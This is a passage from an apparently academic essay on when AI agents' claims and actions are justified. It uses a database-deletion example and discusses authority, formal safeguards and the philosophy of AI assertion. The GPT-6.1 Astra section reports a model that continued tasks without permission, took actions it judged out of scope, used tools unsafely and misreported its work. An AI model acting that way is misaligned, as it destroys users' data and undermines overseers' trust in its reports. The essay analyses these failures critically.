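Mandelkern and Dorst also respond to the evidence for the knowledge norm. "Miriam lost, but I don't know that she lost" sounds wrong, but so does "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost", and it would be absurd to conclude that people should assert only what they would bet their lives on. They tentatively propose that a speaker must act as if she were certain while making an assertion, however weak her evidence, but they admit that they can't explain why such a rule exists.

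Jill would be unwise to bet her savings on Claire at even odds, since on average she would lose half of them. So if a probability of a quarter is enough for an assertion, no single fixed standard can govern both saying and doing. Greenberg's version avoids this problem because it lets the standard vary with what each act puts at risk. A storage agent could face a similar choice if there were a 40 per cent chance that the finance team created a database and a 10 per cent chance for each of six other teams. "Finance" would be a helpful answer to an engineer who wants to know whom to ask first, but a 40 per cent chance would be a terrible reason to send finance the only copy of the data.

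If assertion works as Mandelkern and Dorst describe, readers need to know the context of an unhedged sentence to judge how much evidence supports it. This is one more reason for the agent's memory note to record that context.

### Being right and having an excuse

In *Justification and the Truth-Connection*, Littlejohn holds that a belief is justified only when the believer's reasons show that she is right, so no false belief is justified. He also holds that to justify an act, one must show that the person acted rightly or had sufficient reason for any wrong she did.

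Most philosophers accept that a person can have a justified false belief. If a vivid hallucination convinces someone there is an owl outside her window, they say her belief was justified because it was reasonable on her evidence. Littlejohn thinks this confuses a justification with an excuse. A justification shows that a person did what she should have done, whereas an excuse shows her in a good light even though she didn't. He argues that we call beliefs justified to pick out those that are fit to use in deciding what to do, and a false belief isn't fit for that.

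He therefore separates judging a person from judging her belief. The person who hallucinated the owl is justified in believing in it, in the sense that nobody can blame her, but her belief is not justified. The same separation applies to conduct, since a decent person can do wrong through innocent ignorance and a selfish one can do the right thing. Musgrave could agree with much of this, because he also judged believers separately from what they believe. They disagree about whether a reasonable believer's false belief should be called justified.

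An obvious objection is that the standard gives people no guidance. Suppose a second engineer has the same evidence, but her database turns out to have one forgotten user who didn't show up in the logs or the scheduler. Both engineers have done everything anyone could ask, yet by this standard only one has a justified belief. Littlejohn can reply that his verdict on the two people is the same. But before the deletion, each engineer needs a rule about evidence to decide what to do, and being told to believe only what is true doesn't help.

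Excuses can also make a norm too easy to defend. McGlynn (2007) complains that defenders of a norm of assertion answer almost every apparent counterexample by calling it an excusable violation, and that Hawthorne and Stanley assume this reply is satisfactory. If every reasonable breach counts as excused, it is hard to see what could show that the norm is wrong. Littlejohn's use of excuses is less open to this complaint because he has a separate reason to distinguish the person from the belief. He still needs a case where the difference between an excuse and a justification matters to somebody.

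The forgotten user may be such a case. If the second engineer's deletion was justified, the company has lost data but she has done nothing that needs to be put right. If she was only excused, the company may owe that user an apology and compensation, even though it has no reason to discipline the engineer. The second description seems closer to how people treat honest mistakes.

The view is harder to apply to a calculated risk. Suppose an engineer is 95 per cent sure that no service uses a database, makes a backup and deletes it, and a service then fails for an hour. She relied only on the claims that the database was very likely unused and that an outage would be tolerable, and both may have been true. By Littlejohn's own standard for acts, she may have had sufficient reason to risk the outage, so the deletion could be justified even though a service was using the database.

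### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each view to the engineer who is 99.5 per cent sure and has no backup. The last column assumes instead that a forgotten user exists.

| View | May she say flatly that no service uses it? | May she delete it without calling the owner? | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm, with one standard for knowledge | Yes | Yes | She breaks the norm but has an excuse |
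| Knowledge norm, with stakes | Not while she is deciding about the deletion | No | She breaks the norm but has an excuse |
| Functional account | Yes | No, because prudence forbids it | Her assertion breaks the norm, with an excuse |
| Greenberg | Yes, if little depends on the report | No, because more is at stake | It depends on what makes a belief faulty |
| Mandelkern and Dorst | Yes, and on much weaker evidence | Their norm covers only speech | Her assertion was still proper |
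| Littlejohn | Her belief is justified if her reasons show that she is right | Only if deleting it now is right | Her belief is not justified, but she has an excuse |

The knowledge norm with one standard is the only view in the table that clearly permits her to skip the call, which counts heavily against using it as a rule for an agent. If knowledge varies with the stakes, she may no longer skip the call, but writing a harmless sentence also becomes improper. Greenberg's approach handles both cases correctly because it applies one norm and lets the required evidence depend on the act, as the action threshold does.

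The call has a further use, because the owner can also say whether the engineer may delete the database at all.

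## The view that an act needs both a supported claim and authority

Suppose the company had asked the agent only for a report on its storage. The logs are complete, the job scheduler lists no jobs that use the database, every team confirms that it doesn't use it, and no reasonable doubt remains that the database is unused. The agent still shouldn't delete the database, because nobody asked it to delete anything. Better evidence lowers the risk that the deletion will break a service, but it doesn't authorize the agent to delete the database.

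On this view, an act needs both a supported claim and authority, which is permission for that particular act from someone entitled to give it. A person gives permission by doing something, such as signing a policy or answering yes to a request. Evidence can show that the person gave permission, but being able to predict the answer isn't enough. If a database's owner has approved 99 of 100 deletion requests, the agent can expect her to approve the next one, but she hasn't approved it yet, and she may be the only person who knows why she refused the other request.

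Authority can't replace evidence either. An owner who says "Delete it if nothing uses it" has given conditional permission, and the agent has to find out whether the condition holds. Even when the owner gave an unconditional order to erase a customer's data, the agent needed evidence that the order came from her and that it had found the right database.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent has actual authority to do something if it is reasonable to conclude, from what the principal (such as an employer) says or does towards the agent, that the principal wants it done. Some of this authority is implied. Someone whose job is to review stored data may open the logs without a separate instruction, because nobody could do the review otherwise. This implied authority doesn't extend to deleting the data, because deletion isn't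 a normal part of a review.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal leads an outsider to believe. Suppose a company makes a man its head of purchasing but privately tells him to spend no more than £1,000 on any order. If he orders goods for £5,000 from a supplier who has no reason to suspect a limit, the company will usually have to pay. He had apparent authority to place the order but no actual authority, so the company can still hold him to account.

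An AI agent's login works much like that job title. When the cloud provider receives a deletion command with the company's valid credentials, it has good reason to treat the command as the company's. But the credentials don't show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to send it. If an engineer asks why the agent deleted the database and is told that its account had the necessary access rights, the engineer learns only that the agent was able to delete it.

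Under the law, an agent also can't create apparent authority just by claiming it, because the outsider's belief has to come from something the principal did. A similar rule would make sense for an AI agent's memory. If the agent writes "The owner approved this deletion" in a note, and the software later treats the note as the owner's approval, the software has laundered a permission in the way Romanchuk and Bondar described for claims.

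Courts developed these rules for people and organisations, so they apply to software only by analogy. Legal liability for what a system states is a separate matter.

### Alglave and Cousot: when a claim is reliable

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) turn the two requirements into conditions that software can check. The title, which means "This is not a pipe", is the caption in Magritte's painting of a pipe. Similarly, a message that a check succeeded, or that someone consented, represents a fact or a permission but isn't one.

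They separate three knowledge bases, each with its own facts and rules for drawing conclusions:

| Knowledge base | Contents | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The facts and rules that the company accepts, including any that the running system can't see | Which services exist, how often jobs run, who owns each database |
| Sources | Facts extracted from files, pages and tool results, with their consequences | What the access logs and the job scheduler record |
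| Current context | The messages selected for one call to a component, with their consequences | The task and the agent's earlier note |

Within each knowledge base, the rules may support only a claim ("justified only"), only its negation ("refuted only"), both, or neither. "Neither" matters most for the storage agent, because a service may be using the database even if the rules don't support the claim that one is.

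For Alglave and Cousot, a claim is reliable only if it meets five conditions:

- The message asserts this claim, and doesn't merely mention something related.
- The message has the status "justified only" in the current context.
- The item of source information that the message stands for has that status in the sources.
- The claim itself has that status in the domain knowledge.
- The source item supports this particular claim.

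The last condition is there because software often stores different facts under one label. In the paper's example, an app reduces a clear passport scan and a blurred one to the same thumbnail. The thumbnail shows that the app received an image, but not that anyone can read the digits in it. Merging the scans can also produce a contradiction. If the clear scan is usable and the blurred one isn't, the thumbnail is both usable and unusable, although neither scan is both.

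The agent could make the same mistake by storing both "no request in 90 days" and "no service uses this database" as "unused". Its note would be justified in the current context because nothing there contradicts it, and the logs would justify the label in the sources. But if the company's accepted facts establish only that there were no requests for 90 days, "No service uses this database" has the status "neither" in the domain knowledge, and Alglave and Cousot would classify it as an unsupported assertion. They also prove that, for a finite set of rules, exactly one of the mergers the designers allow is the simplest that still gives exact answers to questions chosen in advance. A company could therefore simplify its agent's memory safely if it knew beforehand which distinctions would matter.

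### Five checks before an act

A reliable claim isn't yet a reason to let the agent act. In Alglave and Cousot's framework, a safeguard examines each event that the system proposes, such as a reading, a check or a change to a file, and lets it happen only if it passes five checks:

- Validity: every claim that the event asserts is reliable, and the specification gives a meaning to the event, to earlier events and to the state of the world.
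- Required claims: there is a reliable message for every claim that the specification requires at that point.
- Evidence: each claim that needs evidence has a record that the event cites, and nothing that happened later has invalidated that record.
- Authority: every permission that the event needs appears in the history of events.
- Proposed change: the event would change the world in the way recorded, and the rules allow that change.

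If an agent was asked only for a report, the safeguard would block the deletion because the history contains no permission for it, even if the agent passed the checks on validity, required claims and evidence. More evidence wouldn't change the result.

The safeguard checks whether cited evidence is still current, but it checks only whether a required permission appears somewhere in the history. If the owner approves the deletion on Monday and withdraws her approval on Tuesday, the approval still counts on Wednesday, so the company has to write a rule that requires a new approval after a withdrawal. A permission also counts if an earlier event's authority field lists it, so the company must make sure that the agent can't fill in that field itself.

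### The passport that was ready

In Alglave and Cousot's example, an app helps a woman called Oma renew her British passport. Oma selects the renewal route, the app checks her photograph and then her form, and she confirms the draft. Under the domain rule, a draft is ready if its photograph is acceptable, its form is complete and Oma has confirmed it. The app proposes to mark the draft as ready and cites Oma's selection, the photograph and form checks, and her confirmation. The proposal passes all five checks, so the safeguard accepts it.

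Oma then edits the form, and a service records the edit. The app now proposes to mark the new draft as ready, citing the same four events. The old form check is still correct about the old draft, but the app is using it as evidence about the new one. The context contains a message that the new draft is ready, and nothing there contradicts it, but the claim has the status "neither" in both the sources and the domain knowledge.

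The proposal fails four of the five checks. Its message makes an unsupported claim, and no reliable message establishes that the new draft is ready. The old form check is out of date, and the proposal cites no checks on the new draft. Oma has confirmed only the old draft, so the proposal also lacks authority. It passes the check on the proposed change because the rules allow the app to mark the current draft as ready. To get the proposal accepted, the app must check the picture and the form again and ask Oma to confirm the new draft.

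A successful readiness check doesn't give the app permission to submit the application. In the example, the readiness message can mean only that the app's own check succeeded. Oma's permission to submit must come in a separate message or event.

The example also includes a neural network that, given the same context, can report either that the draft Oma confirmed is ready or that a draft nobody has fully checked is ready. The safeguard accepts the first message because it is supported, and rejects the second. The safeguard therefore doesn't depend on the network being consistent, as long as every message goes through the checks.

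In the database case, a new service could have the same effect as Oma's edit. If a team connects one after the agent has read the logs, the safeguard should reject the search as evidence for a later deletion, provided the software recorded the connection.

### What a guard has to see

Suppose instead that Oma edits the form before the app marks it as ready, and no service records the edit. The history is then the same as if she had left the form alone. A guard that checks only this history must accept the proposal in both situations or reject it in both, though it should accept it in only one.

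Alglave and Cousot prove that such a guard can accept every acceptable act and no unacceptable one if and only if any two possible situations it can't distinguish require the same decision. When that condition fails, the most permissive guard that never wrongly accepts an act accepts only acts that would be acceptable in every situation consistent with what it observes. The app needs another service that reports edits, because reasoning longer about the same history won't reveal the missing edit.

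The agent's 90 days of logs look the same whether or not a year-end accounting job exists, so a guard with no other evidence must block the deletion in both cases. Similarly, if the owner withdraws her approval in an unrecorded phone call, no guard can detect this.

This guard does not use probabilities. If the company lists a situation in which an unlogged service uses the database, the guard blocks the deletion until an observation rules that situation out, however improbable it is. If the company leaves it off the list, the guard ignores it. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which is much the same judgment as setting an action threshold.

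The framework also requires the company to supply the domain knowledge, or at least upper and lower limits on it. The company must specify what each message means and asserts, which sources support which claims, how the software selects the context, who has authority and what the policy is. Alglave and Cousot don't claim to verify any of this. If the company lists the wrong person as the database's owner, the safeguard will enforce the wrong permission.

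They check their definitions with Lean and Z3, two programs for verifying formal reasoning, and implement them in a software library with examples about passports, disrupted journeys and transcription. This is good evidence that the checks follow from the definitions, but not that a company could write down its domain knowledge well enough for the checks to be useful. They also point out that a safeguard can be sound even if it rejects everything the system proposes.

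### Proposing an act and determining it

The agent could send the wrong command even with the owner's permission. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a rule to prevent this: a component that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes, but must not determine which action it executes.

The rule was originally about figures. Wu led the development of a system that answered sales staff's questions about company data, such as how many phones a city's shops had sold. A language model could help work out what the user was asking, but an ordinary program then tried to match the request to one of a few thousand question templates. If it found a match, the system restated the question in plain language for the user to confirm, and the program turned the confirmed question into a database query. The same question always produced the same query. If nothing matched, the system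 declined to answer and suggested questions it could answer.

For actions, Wu would have the program turn each confirmed request into exactly one effect and refuse requests it doesn't support. The storage agent could propose a deletion, and the program would show the engineer the database's name, the action and whether a backup exists. Once she agreed, the program would run only that command, so the model couldn't then switch to another database or add a step.

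Wu calls the version for actions a hypothesis and hasn't built such a system. The account of the sales system gives no accuracy figures, so the case for the rule rests on its design rather than on a measured reduction in errors. The design makes sense where the same few kinds of request recur and a mistake does more harm than a refusal, as with deleting databases. It would work poorly for an agent doing open-ended research, because most of its requests would match nothing on the list.

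A confirmation can also mislead if it leaves out information the user needs. Wu observes that in financial reporting, restating a question without the accounting basis is worse than not restating it, because it gives the user false assurance. "Delete unused database?" would have the same fault, since it encourages the engineer to approve the deletion without questioning whether the database is unused. The engineer may also lack the authority to decide. Wu's rule ensures that the system does what someone confirmed, so the company still needs something like Alglave and Cousot's authority check to establish that this person is entitled to approve the deletion.

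### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives different remedies for two kinds of failure. An assistant may understand a task but carry it out badly, for example by giving the wrong dose for a medicine. To reduce the harm from such errors, OpenAI wants the assistant to try to avoid mistakes of fact and reasoning, express uncertainty, control side effects and stay within bounds. An assistant may also misunderstand what the user wants, so OpenAI wants it to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

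The assistant must also follow the "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. This resembles part of the authority check, since a model can't decide whether it may act without deciding whose instructions to follow.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the changes clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A request for action can rest on a false premise, just as a question can. An engineer who writes "Delete the unused database" is giving an order and also assuming that the database is unused. A model that finds that the database is in use should tell her before it does anything.

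Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the company's Claude models, sets a demanding standard of honesty but makes an exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives the examples of arguing as devil's advocate and playing a character. That exception can't sensibly extend to tool calls. Claude misleads nobody by saying in a story that it has deleted a database, but sending the deletion command in the middle of the story would still delete the database.

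*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about not helping. This standard covers what Claude says about its own work, so a model could meet it while doing something nobody had authorised, as long as it reported the act truthfully.

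Both companies therefore use different standards for statements and actions. They judge statements mainly by accuracy and candour. For actions, OpenAI also considers the user's intentions, the limits of the task and the side effects, and Anthropic gives Claude some freedom to decline. These are instructions, though, and a model may not follow them.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

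Some of the failures concerned authority. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Others concerned claims, because the model did not always accurately report what it had and hadn't done. Users need protection from both kinds of failure, since an honest report doesn't restore data deleted without authorisation, and users can't check even an authorised deletion if the report of it is false.

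The press accounts give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra and describe no individual test, so they don't show how often the model overstepped or how serious the consequences could have been. They do show that OpenAI considered the problem bad enough to hold back the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found a related failure in simulated tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the earlier model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for reasons such as the lack of an explicit ban. The lack of a ban isn't enough, because someone with authority has to permit the act.

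### When the instructions are vague

People rarely spell out everything they permit. If a manager tells the agent to "clean up our storage", she may want it to delete unused databases, move them to cheaper storage or just list them. A critic could say that authority is too vague a condition to be useful, since the agent has to guess what she meant even for a simple task.

Under the law of agency, a vague instruction authorises what the agent could reasonably take it to mean, given what the agent knows about the principal's aims, so the principal doesn't have to list every permitted act. "Clean up our storage" plausibly covers deleting temporary files that the company's software recreates when needed, but much less plausibly covers destroying the only copy of customer records.

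OpenAI similarly expects models that work on long tasks to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* describes a default of acting broadly unless told otherwise. That default is useful for deciding which topics Claude should help with, but it is more dangerous when Claude holds the credentials for a database.

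A deeper version of the objection is that if the agent has to judge how likely it is that the manager meant to permit the deletion, permission looks like just another uncertain claim, and a supported claim seems to be enough after all. The agent does need evidence of permission, and it may need an action threshold for that evidence. But only some facts count as evidence that she gave permission, such as her words, her role and the company's past practice. The size of the saving may help to explain what she probably meant, but it can't make up for her not having meant it. If she wanted only a list, the deletion was unauthorised however much money it saved, although the agent may have had an excuse.

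### Asking at every step

The other common objection is that an agent that keeps asking for permission isn't very useful. A company with 1,000 databases to review doesn't want 1,000 messages. People who get too many requests also tend to approve them without reading, so more requests can reduce their real control. Wu accepts that a user may confirm something carelessly.

OpenAI seems to have met this difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model got better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished, but worse at staying in scope. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline.

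Some of the conflict disappears if the agent can distinguish an obstacle from a limit. A query that times out is an obstacle, and the agent can run it again or split it into smaller ones. If the finance team has denied the agent access to its logs, that is a limit, and using another account's password to get around it would be wrong however useful the logs were. The agent can't always tell the two apart, because a refused login may only be a faulty setting, so it's a good idea to ask when it is unsure.

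A single grant of authority can cover many steps. In the passport example, the app checks Oma's picture and form without asking her, and needs her confirmation only before it marks the draft as ready. A company can also give standing permission for a class of acts. For example, it might let the agent delete any database that is tagged "temporary", has had no requests for 90 days and has a tested backup. If that covers 900 of the 1,000 databases and the other 100 belong to four teams, the agent needs to send only four messages, each listing that team's databases and what it found out about them.

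Emergencies are harder, because the agent may have to act when nobody is available to ask. If intruders are copying data out of the database overnight, waiting for the owner to wake up could do more damage than any mistake the agent might make. The company can plan for this as well, perhaps by authorising the agent to cut the database's network connection but not to delete anything. If it hasn't planned, many people would forgive the agent for cutting the connection, much as they forgive someone who breaks a neighbour's window to put out a fire. They would be slower to forgive it for deleting the database, since cutting the connection would have stopped the theft.

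Standing permission also needs a review date. Permission to delete anything tagged "temporary" may be safe in June, but it could be disastrous by December if another team has started using the tag for records it is holding for the auditors.

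## The view that only people and institutions can be justified

On one view, only people and institutions can be justified: developers in what they build, companies in what they permit, and users in what they accept. On this view, asking whether an AI agent was justified is a category mistake, like asking whether a thermostat was justified in turning on the heating. If the agent relies on an out-of-date permission and deletes the records held for the auditors, the managers who investigate will want to know who gave the permission and why nobody reviewed it, and they probably won't ask whether the agent was justified.

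Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give perhaps the strongest argument for this view. Most people who write about the ethics of AI agree that a machine can't be morally responsible for what it does. But asserting something is also an act for which the speaker is responsible. If machines can't be responsible for their acts, they can't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output by itself gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything. It can justify a belief or an act only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

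Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation of why machines aren't responsible is more controversial. They say that to hold something responsible, we must be able to imagine it feeling remorse and deserving punishment, and that we recognise remorse partly from people's faces and voices. If someone told us that a machine shaped like a filing cabinet was sorry, we couldn't tell whether it was. Many philosophers deny that minds are tied to bodies in this way. Sparrow and Flenady reply that the rest of their argument works for anyone who agrees, for whatever reason, that machines can't be responsible.

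### Brandom: asserting as making a commitment

The premise that speakers are responsible for their assertions comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On his account, someone who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it with reasons. She also ought to accept what follows from it and reject what is incompatible with it. If she says an object is made entirely of copper, she ought to agree that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium.

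Brandom treats actions as commitments too. A judgment commits a person to a view of how things are, and an action commits her to how things will be, so her words and conduct should be consistent. He imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child isn't about to grab a toy and run, and doesn't know that the sentence calls for any such action, so Brandom says the child can't really mean it.

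A speaker who breaks such a commitment normally suffers for it, if only by annoying people or losing their trust. In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025), the computational linguist David Schlangen argues that speakers make a commitment only if they can face consequences for breaking it, and that chatbots therefore don't assert anything.

He also worries about the listener. If a manager asks an engineer how she knows that no service uses a database, the engineer can say that a colleague checked. The colleague then has to defend the claim. If she learned it from an AI agent, she can ask the agent for its evidence, but the agent has nothing to lose if the evidence is bad. She has to answer for the claim herself, which she may not have expected.

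Schlangen doubts that the obvious remedies work. Users can abandon a model that gives bad answers, and its developer can retrain it, but this makes the model accountable only for its answers in general, not for the one the engineer relied on. Citing a source for every claim helps little if the model is equally unreliable about sources. He thinks an unsupported claim does less harm if it is soon tested, as it would be if the engineer opened the job scheduler before anyone deleted anything.

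Brandom's account could also support a different conclusion, because he holds that people acquire commitments partly through how others treat them. For example, someone counts as a good chess player only if players whose judgment she respects recognise her as one. Many users already treat chatbots as speakers who can be challenged, so one could argue that these users have given chatbots the status of speakers. But Brandom thinks the recognition must be mutual, so the chess player must also recognise the others' authority to judge her. A chatbot may withdraw a claim when a user objects, but it is doubtful that this alone shows it recognises the user's authority.

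### Butlin and Viebahn's two conditions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system is capable of assertion only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to be true or informative. A pre-trained language model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text, fails this condition because its outputs only have to be probable. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further. If they train it to give correct answers, or answers that its sources support, its outputs may acquire a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model still fails the second condition.

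As Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain, being open to sanction has three parts:

- Other people keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

A fine-tuned storage agent could meet the first two. Engineers can record its mistakes, and human ratings of earlier answers may have shaped how it responds. Butlin and Viebahn use an imaginary thermometer to show why they want the third. Users press a button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but it seems absurd to say that the users have punished it or that its readings are assertions.

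They suggest that losing credibility could be bad for a system only if it had interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. They see little reason to think current chatbots meet either requirement. If they are right, making a model more accurate wouldn't by itself enable it to assert things, since a very accurate model might still have nothing to lose.

Williams and Bayne object that young children don't clearly pass this test either. When a toddler says "zoo!" after a day out, losing credibility would hardly be bad for her, and she may only partly understand what she is saying. They call her a "proto-asserter", as a child taking a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking, and they think chatbots belong in the same broad category. The thermometer doesn't belong there, because it can't explain or defend a reading or switch from stating facts to telling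 a story.

In one experiment they cite, researchers found patterns of activity inside the models that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting those patterns, the researchers made the models treat false statements as true. This suggests that the models have something a little like beliefs, but it doesn't suggest that anything is bad for them, so it isn't evidence that they meet Butlin and Viebahn's third requirement.

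Others think the tests themselves are at fault. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever predict that philosophers who apply current theories of assertion to machines will find them too centred on human beings. They suggest that a more abstract notion of assertion could fit machines, but don't develop one. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that a model's words have no literal meaning, because meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. If so, the agent's sentence wouldn't be a claim. An engineer could still write the same sentence and check it against the logs, and the deletion command would still delete the database.

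### The argument from respect

A different argument starts from what people in a conversation owe each other. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches his conclusion in six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
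3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models can't make assertions.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Almotahari defends by looking at how we treat the models. In a joint activity that requires cooperation, someone who receives discursive respect ought to return it, because otherwise she benefits from the other person's effort without doing her share. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while he is mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would have owed it respect in return. He suggests that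 we owe chatbots none because rudeness can't harm them, whereas it can make a person feel small.

One could accept that we owe the chatbot nothing and still deny that it is therefore incapable of respect. Perhaps a system can give proper weight to a user's goal even if no one can treat it unfairly. Almotahari allows that an adult may show discursive respect to a very young child without being owed any in return, because the adult is a caretaker. An assistant built to serve its users might be in a similar position. He would answer that such exchanges aren't cooperative conversations in his sense. That answer would protect his conclusion about assertion but weaken his reason for saying that models are incapable of respect.

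His conclusion is also narrower than Sparrow and Flenady's. He uses "assertion" as a technical term for one way of passing on knowledge, and he accepts that language models may pass it on in another way, as reliable clocks or macaques' alarm calls do. This seems right, and it counts against the claim that a machine's output by itself gives nobody a reason to believe anything. A low reading on a thermometer that has always been accurate gives you a reason to think it is cold outside, whether or not the thermometer's maker accepts responsibility for the reading. The engineer can treat the agent's sentence in the same way if she knows how reliable the agent is on databases like hers, even though no speaker has given her his word that the sentence is true.

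### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps the speaker is the person or institution responsible for the machine. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel, who compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. The girl says the words, but her father is responsible for the request.

It is often hard to say who the father would be. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about medieval history, nobody at the company that built it has considered the answer or decided to give it. The storage agent is an easier case because one company deployed it and uses its reports. Green and Michel describe a similar arrangement in which a police department lets an AI system issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses them.

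Butlin and Viebahn see a difficulty even with treating the agent's output as proxy speech. A spokesman who reads out a script only passes on someone else's assertion, but one who chooses his own words makes assertions himself about what his employer thinks, and people can criticise him if he gets that wrong. Nobody at the company had a view about the database until the storage agent reported one, so the agent isn't reading a script. But if it is like the spokesman who chooses his own words, it needs the abilities that proxy speech was supposed to make unnecessary.

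The company can avoid the puzzle by agreeing in advance to answer for the agent's reports, whoever counts as their author. That gives the engineer somebody to complain to, but no evidence about the database. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) argues that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't supply the grounds for it, and that a certificate doesn't make anyone responsible for the claim.

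### Does the same argument rule out action?

Not all the arguments about assertion extend to action. Butlin and Viebahn require speakers to be open to sanction because assertion is a social practice with rules. Chopping down a tree isn't a social practice, and someone alone on an island can do it. Almotahari's argument is about conversation, and deleting a database doesn't require someone to talk to. Brandom's account does extend to action, because it treats both acts and judgments as commitments that a person must be ready to justify.

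On a demanding version of this view, an act requires an intention and someone who can answer for it, so the storage agent doesn't act. The company deletes the database using the agent, as it might use a script. This description is natural when someone ordered the deletion. It fits less well when the company asked only for a report, because then nobody intended to delete anything. The loss of the database looks more like an accident, such as a burst pipe, except that the agent first searched the logs and picked out a database that appeared to be unused.

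On a minimal view, goal-directed behaviour shaped by feedback is enough for action. The agent tries a different query when the first one times out, and its training may have rewarded that kind of persistence. On this view, it therefore acts when it deletes the database, whether or not it has intentions in the full human sense. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which researchers made a model start or stop a task, such as translating English into Spanish, by altering its internal states. They take this as a sign that those states partly function as intentions. Defenders of the minimal view still have to specify how much flexibility action requires, since the self-calibrating thermometer also responds to feedback.

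The minimal view describes the deletion better, but it doesn't refute the claim that only people can be justified. A cat that has learned to open a cupboard acts in this minimal sense, but its owner doesn't expect it to have a justification. The engineer can likewise say that the agent deleted the database and still hold that only the people who gave it the password have to justify themselves.

Speech and action also differ in practice. A reader can decline to rely on an agent's report if nobody will vouch for it, but a deletion takes effect whether or not anyone accepts responsibility for it. A company that wants someone to answer for what its agent does therefore has to decide who that is before giving the agent credentials.

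### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later law

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for what a chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling. The airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page that set out this policy.

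Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

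The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't need to decide whether chatbots can assert things. The tribunal held the airline responsible for a statement that nobody at the airline had made and that contradicted the airline's policy. Like the law on apparent authority, the decision protected an outsider who had relied on what the company presented.

That case was about a statement, while *Mobley v. Workday*, also in 2024, was about decisions to reject job applicants. A federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to sue Workday, which supplies software that helps employers screen applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent by helping to decide whom to reject. She didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated against him. The "agent" in that ruling is the company, not its software. A California law known as AB 316, in force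 since January 2026, similarly stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

These decisions and laws rule out the machine as a culprit, but they don't show how to divide the loss among the companies involved. The storage company may have bought its agent from one firm, which built it on another firm's model. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that companies are deploying agents, including agents that delete databases, before the law and regulators are ready for them.

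### Judging a system without blaming it

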